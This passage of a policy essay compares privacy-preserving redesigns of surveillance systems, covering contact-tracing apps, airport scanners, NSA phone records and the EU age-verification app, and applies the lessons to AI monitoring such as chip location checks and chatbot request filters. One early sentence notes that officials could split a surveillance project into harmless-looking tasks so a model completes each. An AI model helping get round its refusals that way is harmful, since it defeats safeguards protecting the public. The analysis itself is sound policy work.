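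Contractual limits can be hard to enforce, even if the supplier has every right to insist on them. On a classified network, the supplier may be unable to see how its customer uses the model. Microsoft was able to act against Unit 8200 after journalists exposed the unit's activities, but journalists are less likely to learn about secret work. Training the model to refuse reduces this problem because the refusal doesn't depend on the supplier noticing the misuse. But officials could divide a surveillance project into tasks that look harmless, such as translating messages or matching two lists of names, and the model might carry out each one.

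The restriction also binds only one supplier. The Pentagon can use other companies' models, and the D.C. Circuit's reading of the law gives those companies a reason to avoid similar clauses. Congress could instead pass a law forbidding the use of AI for mass domestic surveillance. This would bind every agency and supplier, and it would answer the complaint that a private company was making the decision. People would still need a way to discover violations and challenge them in court.

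## Cases in which surveillance was removed and the function kept

A law or contract can forbid an operator from misusing data it still holds. Removing the data gives stronger protection, but only helps if the system can still do its job. Contact-tracing apps, airport body scanners, American telephone surveillance and the EU's age checks all have versions that reveal less than an earlier or rival design. Comparing each version with that design can show what it lost.

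### Two designs for contact tracing

During the COVID-19 pandemic, health authorities wanted to warn people who had spent time near an infected person. Patients could name their friends but not the stranger beside them on a train. Phones could detect such contacts by exchanging short-range Bluetooth signals and recording which other phones had been close. The main dispute was over who would determine whom to warn.

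#### Singapore's TraceTogether

Singapore launched the first national system of this kind in March 2020. Bay, Kek and colleagues (2020), in *BlueTrace*, describe how it works.

1. A user registers a phone number, and the health authority's server links it to a random user number.
2. The server encrypts the user number to make temporary identifiers and sends the phone a supply of them. Only the health authority has the key.
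3. Phones that come close to each other swap identifiers, which change about every 15 minutes, and store the ones they receive.
4. If the user tests positive, an official asks for the phone's stored record.
5. The authority decrypts the identifiers, looks up the phone numbers, estimates who was nearby and for how long, and calls those people.

The identifiers keep changing, so a stranger with a Bluetooth receiver can't follow anyone for long, but the government can recover a list of a patient's contacts from the uploaded record.

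#### Google and Apple's design

Google's *Exposure Notification Cryptography Specification* (2020) sets out the design that the company developed with Apple. It reverses the direction in which information travels.

1. Each phone creates a random key every day and keeps it secret.
2. From that key it computes identifiers for each ten-minute interval, up to 144 a day, and broadcasts them.
3. Other phones nearby store the identifiers they hear.
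4. If the user tests positive and agrees, the phone uploads its daily keys for the infectious period, for example the last 14 days.
5. A server combines these keys with those of other patients and sends the whole list to every phone.
6. Each phone recomputes the patients' identifiers and compares them with the ones it has heard. If it finds a match that was close and long enough, it warns its owner.

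The comparison happens on the contact's own phone, so the server never receives a list of contacts. Sending everyone the same data is cheap enough to be practical. If 10,000 people tested positive in a day and each uploaded 14 keys, the keys and their start times would take up about 2.8 megabytes. Each phone would then compute

10,000 × 14 × 144 ≈ 20 million identifiers,

which is a modest amount of work for a modern phone.

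In terms of the working test, the phone's owner learns the answer and the state learns nothing about the contact. But a person who met only one other person on the day of the exposure can still guess who was infected. The specification also bars the server from keeping metadata about uploads, which could include a patient's network address. That is a restriction, because the server's operator could break the rule. Police who seized two phones and got past their security could in principle show that the owners had met by comparing one phone's keys with the identifiers stored on the other.

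### The police and TraceTogether

Singapore's ministers had assured the public that the government would use TraceTogether data only for contact tracing. On 4 January 2021, Tan told Parliament that the police could obtain the data for criminal investigations because the Criminal Procedure Code let them obtain any data (*Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used*, 2021). This power also covered the national check-in system and a tracing device for migrant workers, according to CSIS's *Singapore’s Updated TraceTogether Privacy Policy Could Erode Public Trust*.

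The next day the minister responsible, Balakrishnan (2021), said in *Clarification on the Usage of TraceTogether Data* that he had not thought of the Code when he gave his earlier assurances. He said the police could get the data only by ordering someone involved in an investigation to produce a phone or a TraceTogether token, a small device for people who didn't use the app. The police had already used the data once, in a murder investigation, according to a news report reposted by the blog If Only Singaporeans (2021).

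The system needed no conversion for police use, because the police had the legal power to demand the device and the state already had the key to decrypt its contents. The same order to a user of the Google and Apple system would have given police a phone containing random numbers, and the government would have had no key to turn them into names.

Within days, the country's digital ministry (MDDI) published *Upcoming Legislative Provisions For Usage Of Data From Digital Contact Tracing Solutions* (2021), which acknowledged the government's error and promised a law. Parliament passed the law in February. MDDI's *Amendments In Covid-19 (Temporary Measures) Act* (2021) explains that the police could now use the data only for seven categories of serious offence, including terrorism, murder, kidnapping and rape. Officials who misused the data faced up to two years in prison and a fine of up to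 S$20,000. The law overrode any other statute and required agencies to delete the data as soon as practicable after the pandemic.

This did narrow police power, but it didn't remove it, and it came ten months after the app's launch. In a speech, the opposition Workers' Party (2021) asked why nobody in government had corrected the ministers' assurances in that time. Participation rose from 78% when Balakrishnan spoke to more than 80% on 1 February, though the government was also preparing to require the app or token for entry to many public places.

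### What the private design achieved

The United Kingdom tested a centralised app on the Isle of Wight in the spring of 2020 and abandoned it in June for Google and Apple's decentralised design. The government said the first app had detected only 4% of nearby iPhones, because Apple limited how apps could use Bluetooth in the background. TraceTogether had a similar problem, and Bay and colleagues describe a mode in which users kept the app open and turned the phone face down to save power. Apple and Google gave background access to apps that used their design, so the more private app also worked better. That advantage came from Apple's control of the iPhone, so it is weak evidence about the merits of either form of cryptography.

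The replacement app launched in England and Wales on 24 September 2020. Wymant and colleagues studied its effect to the end of 2020 in *The epidemiological impact of the NHS COVID-19 app* (2021). About 16.5 million people, or 28% of the population, used it regularly, and it sent about 1.7 million warnings. Around 6% of the people it warned later had symptoms and tested positive, similar to the share among close contacts found by human tracers.

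Wymant and colleagues estimated the number of infections that the app prevented in two ways:

- **A model** combined the number of warnings, the chance that a warned person was infected, and assumptions about how many people stayed at home. It gave 284,000 cases averted, with a range of 108,000 to 450,000.
- **A comparison of neighbouring areas** matched places with similar populations but different numbers of app users. It gave 594,000 cases averted, with a range of 317,000 to 914,000.

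A rough calculation shows that the lower estimate is plausible. If 6% of the 1.7 million people warned were infected, that is about 102,000 people. Averting 284,000 cases would mean preventing almost three later infections per infected person, which is possible over several months because each person who stays at home can interrupt a chain of infections. The higher estimate is more doubtful because cautious people may have been both more likely to install the app and less likely to catch the virus, and matching neighbouring areas can't fully remove that difference.

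Kendall, Tsallis and colleagues (2023), in *Epidemiological impacts of the NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales*, extended the analysis to the app's first year. They estimated that the app averted about 1 million cases (range 450,000 to 1.4 million) and 9,600 deaths. According to Med-Tech News' *NHS COVID-19 app retires as research highlights effect*, these were about 13% of the cases and 9% of the deaths that would otherwise have occurred.

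Researchers could make these estimates without knowing who had met whom. The app asked users for the first part of their postcode and sent back anonymous counts of warnings and test results.

#### What health officials lost

Bay and colleagues decided against automatic warnings after talking to Singapore's contact-tracing officials. A human tracer can ask where a meeting took place, which Bluetooth doesn't record. Ten minutes in a sealed room may be riskier than half an hour outdoors. A tracer can also warn the contacts of a contact before anyone tests positive, calm someone who is frightened, and tell the authority how the disease is spreading.

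The private design gives up most of this. The authority doesn't know whom the app has warned, so it can't call those people to offer help or check that they are staying at home. The similar infection rates in England suggest that the app's warnings were, on average, about as well targeted as human tracing, but they don't measure the value of a conversation or of an early map of an outbreak. Singapore reported that TraceTogether and its other digital tools had cut the average tracing time from four days to less than a day and a half. These results can't be compared directly with England's, because Singapore had far fewer infections and different rules.

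England also kept its human tracers, who continued to collect names by telephone. The app supplemented this system but added no names to it. A country that relied on the privacy-preserving app alone would have lost more of the function of contact tracing.

#### Who could change the design back

A health ministry couldn't turn a Google and Apple app into TraceTogether by changing a setting, because the phone's operating system generates the keys by a fixed method and an app can't add a permanent identifier. Google also promised in *COVID-19 Exposure Notification Using Bluetooth Low Energy* that only public health authorities would use the system, and only to manage the pandemic.

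The companies enforced their conditions against a democratic government. In April 2021 the BBC reported that they had blocked an update to the app for England and Wales. The update would have asked infected users to upload a list of the venues where they had checked in, which might have helped find outbreaks but broke the agreement not to collect location data. A design document from the Dutch Ministry of Health likewise says that the choice of protocol partly determined how its app would work.

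Google and Apple, two private companies, had therefore decided what elected governments could do in a health emergency. Their decision protected people from their own governments, but people still had to trust the companies, which could have changed the operating systems. The democratic objection to limits set by AI suppliers applies equally here.

### Airport body scanners

After a passenger tried to blow up an airliner on 25 December 2009, the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) quickly installed full-body scanners. Some used millimetre waves and others used weak X-rays (backscatter). Both types could find objects that a metal detector would miss, but they also produced an image of the passenger's body, which an officer examined in a separate room.

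In July 2011 TSA began installing software that interprets scanner images without anyone examining them. It marks the location of any suspicious object on a body outline that is the same for every passenger, and an officer at the scanner searches that part of the body.

Congress made this compulsory in 2012. The original deadline was 1 June 2012, according to *Advanced Imaging Technology* (2014), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. TSA could extend the deadline by up to a year if the new software was not substantially as effective as the old system or needed more testing, and TSA extended it to 1 June 2013.

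The millimetre-wave scanners met the requirement through a software upgrade. Rapiscan, which made the backscatter scanners, couldn't produce suitable software in time, so TSA ended its contract, according to the agency's *Rapiscan Backscatter Contract Terminated* (2013). The Star-Advertiser's *TSA ends contract with producer of body scanners* reports that TSA was to remove 174 of the machines. EPIC, a privacy group that had sued over the scanners, reported in *TSA "Unplugs, Boxes Up, and Ships Back" X-Ray Body Scanners* (2013) that they were gone by the end of May.

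#### The evidence on detection

In March 2014, TSA had about 740 scanners at almost 160 airports, all using the generic outline. It had kept the function in the sense that scanning continued. It is unclear whether the scanners still found weapons as reliably. TSA doesn't publish detection rates. GAO found that TSA judged the scanners by laboratory tests that left out the officers, who have to find the object after the software marks it. Over two years, about half of the airports with scanners had reported no results from checkpoint drills with mock bombs.

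In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover investigators had smuggled banned items past TSA checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. That result covers the whole checkpoint, and without a similar test of the older system, it can't show that the software made detection worse.

False alarms are another possible drawback. Defense Daily's *ATR Capability for Body Imagers Still High on False Alarms* reports a TSA official's statement that early software at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport produced 70% to 80% false or nuisance alarms, which he considered too many for American airports. False alarms matter for privacy because they usually lead to pat-downs. If new software raised the false-alarm rate from 5% to 15%, another 100 out of every 1,000 innocent passengers would be patted down so that nobody had to see an image. GAO (2014) advised TSA to collect data on false alarms at checkpoints but later closed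 the recommendation as not implemented.

#### A reversible removal

A millimetre-wave scanner still has to measure the body before its software can draw the outline, so a software change could make the image visible again. TSA would also have to persuade Congress to change the law, and passengers might notice officers returning to the viewing rooms. The backscatter machines could still produce detailed body images, and TSA said it would store them until other parts of the government could use them. People entering other government buildings might therefore not have had the protection that airline passengers gained.

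### American telephone records

The National Security Agency (NSA) collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk under Section 215 of the Patriot Act. The records included the numbers, times and durations of calls but not what people said. The agency kept them for five years, so an analyst with a suspect's number could look up whom that person had called, and whom those people had called, before any of them came under suspicion.

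Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, exposed the telephone records programme in 2013. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, investigated it and published the *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014). According to the summary quoted in beSpacific's *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Issues Report*, the Board had not found any threat to the United States in which the programme made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. The Board recommended ending the programme.

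#### A smaller version

In June 2015 Congress passed the USA Freedom Act, which ended the NSA's bulk collection of phone records that November. Telephone companies kept their own records, and the NSA needed a court order based on a specific number or other identifier to obtain them. The companies then supplied the call records for that number and for every number it had been in contact with.

This removed the national archive from the government, but the NSA still received 151 million records in 2016, 534 million in 2017 and 434 million in 2018, including duplicates, according to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. The 2018 records covered more than 19 million telephone numbers. The government had only 11 targets that year, an average of about 1.7 million numbers per target.

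Two steps can produce such totals. If each number has k contacts, two steps from the target reach about k^2 numbers. With 100 contacts each, that is 10,000. Reaching 1.7 million takes an average of about 1,300 contacts each. Most people have far fewer, but a bank or a telemarketer may call thousands of numbers.

#### What the smaller version produced

In 2018 the NSA found that companies had sent it records it had no authority to receive. It couldn't separate them from the rest, so it deleted everything it had collected under the new system. It then suspended the programme and, according to *Statement of Chairman Adam Klein*, decommissioned the equipment that gathered the records. The legal authority lapsed in March 2020.

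The Board's review found that the smaller programme had cost about $100 million over four years and contributed to 15 intelligence reports. Only two contained information that the FBI didn't already have, and one of those led to a new investigation.

This case is weak evidence that a valuable function can survive the removal of surveillance, because neither version appears to have been very valuable. But it shows that an agency's belief in its own system is a poor guide to how much would be lost by removing it. Like Amsterdam's cancellation of SlimmeCheck, it is also a reason to test a monitoring tool before spending years on its safeguards.

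The government would need new legal authority and equipment to restart the collection. But the telephone companies still keep records for their own purposes, so the government could start with some past data. This makes the protection weaker than if the records had never existed.

### The EU's age-verification app

Websites that have to keep out children often ask visitors to click a button saying they are adults, which proves nothing, or to upload an identity document, which reveals far more than their age. The EU has designed an app to avoid both problems. According to the European Commission's *EU age verification* page, the Commission published the app's technical blueprint in July 2025 and has recommended that member states make age-verification tools available by the end of 2026.

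Users must first prove their age. Biometric Update's *Breaking down the European Commission's white label age verification app* describes a demonstration in which the app scans a passport and compares its photograph with a video selfie. The comparison happens on the phone, and no data is sent to an outside server. Users can also prove their age with an EU identity card, through another app that has their date of birth, such as a bank's, or in person at a service point. When a website requests proof of age, the app confirms only that the user is old enough.

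According to the European Commission's *EU Age Verification Blueprint*, a website doesn't receive the user's name or date of birth, and different websites can't use the proofs of age to link a person's visits. But the blueprint supports several age limits, so a site that checked separately whether users were at least 16 and at least 18 could pick out the 16- and 17-year-olds, who make up only about 2% of the population.

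#### Zero-knowledge proofs and linkability

The blueprint attributes these protections to zero-knowledge proofs, but the Commission announced that the app was ready before the proofs worked on every phone. The Next Web's *The EU says its age verification app is ready* (2026) reports that the announcement came on 15 April, when the app was about to enter a pilot phase. Biometric Update reported that month that the proofs were ready to activate on Android but unfinished for the iPhone, and that iPhone users would get a batch of single-use credentials in the meantime.

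Single-use credentials stop two websites from recognising the same visitor by comparing what they received. But a website and the organisation that issued the credential could still identify the visitor by matching their copies, if both kept one and the issuer stored the user's name with its copy. A zero-knowledge proof prevents this matching because the website never receives the credential. In 2024, a group of cryptographers including Jan Camenisch and Anna Lysyanskaya criticised plans for the EU's digital identity wallet for allowing such matching. Countries may integrate the age check into that wallet.

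Even a perfect proof doesn't make the visit anonymous. The website still receives a network address and can recognise a returning browser, and if the user logs in, it may know who they are. Mysterium VPN, which has a commercial interest in private browsing, points out that signing up usually requires a government identity document. It also reports that the Android app has been criticised for depending on a Google service that checks whether a phone is genuine, and that the Electronic Frontier Foundation has warned that governments might later extend the system to broader identity checks.

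#### What remains unknown

Nobody has yet measured how well the app keeps children off adult websites. Its privacy protections also make some cheating harder to investigate. If an adult used a phone to prove their age on behalf of a child, the website couldn't trace who had done it. Designers can limit how many proofs a phone makes, but they can't know who is holding it without checking again.

Converting the age verification app to surveillance could be easier than converting a contact-tracing app. The phone has already read the passport, and the European Commission lets countries customise the software (*Commission urges fast rollout of age verification app*, 2026). A government could use an update to make the app check something else, such as the user's nationality. Researchers would have a good chance of noticing if the country published its version's source code, because they could compare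 it with the public blueprint.

### What made removal possible

Removing surveillance worked best where the function needed a narrow answer that designers could specify in advance. A phone had to determine whether it had been near a patient's phone, and a scanner had to mark a part of the body. The telephone programme, by contrast, was meant to find the people connected to a suspect, so Congress could shorten the list it produced but could not avoid identifying the people on it.

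It also helped that someone could act on the result without telling a distant authority whom it concerned. The person who received the warning could stay at home, and the officer who saw the outline could search the passenger in front of him. The AI tools differ more clearly on this condition than on how sophisticated their cryptography is.

| AI monitoring tool | Is the question narrow? | Can someone act without identifying a person to the authorities? |
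|---|---|---|
| Chip location check | Yes: is the chip in a permitted country? | Largely, because the answer concerns a machine, although investigators need its owner if it fails |
| Totals for large training runs | Yes: is the run above the threshold? | Yes, until a run exceeds it or a customer splits one between accounts |
| Customer checks for remote access | Partly: does a restricted company control the customer? | No, because someone has to establish who owns the customer |
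| Blocking dangerous requests | Partly, because the filter has to judge meaning | Yes, the chatbot can refuse |
| Reporting threats to the police | No, because reviewers weigh the context | No, the police need a name and usually the conversation |

A chip location check is therefore the best candidate for removing surveillance while keeping the function. Most people who installed a contact-tracing app wanted an accurate warning, but a smuggler wants the location check to give the wrong answer. The airport dealt with hostile passengers by putting an officer next to the scanner. Nobody stands beside the chip during a location check, so regulators may still want occasional inspections, just as England kept its human tracers. Inspecting a data centre reveals much less about the public than keeping a register of everyone who rents its chips.

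For conversation scanning, removal would work for refusals but not for referrals, and none of these cases shows a way around that trade-off.

In the contact-tracing and scanner cases, much of the pressure for removal came from outside the body that wanted the data. Google and Apple set conditions for health ministries. TSA began installing the new scanner software in response to privacy concerns from the public and others, and Congress then made it mandatory. AI monitoring often lacks this division. NVIDIA designs its chips and runs Fleet Intelligence, and a chatbot provider writes and runs its own conversation scanner and keeps the conversations. A legislature could apply outside pressure. However, the June 2026 text of the Chip Security Act would let the government keep a register of chip locations and users, even though the main question could be answered with a yes-or-no check.

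Outsiders also need to know whether the private version works. England's app returned anonymous counts, which were enough to estimate how many infections it prevented. TSA failed to collect checkpoint data, which left a basic question about its scanners unanswered. An AI provider that blocked requests without storing them could similarly publish the number of blocks. Outsiders could then tell if the filter had begun to refuse far more requests than before, but not how many attacks it had prevented.
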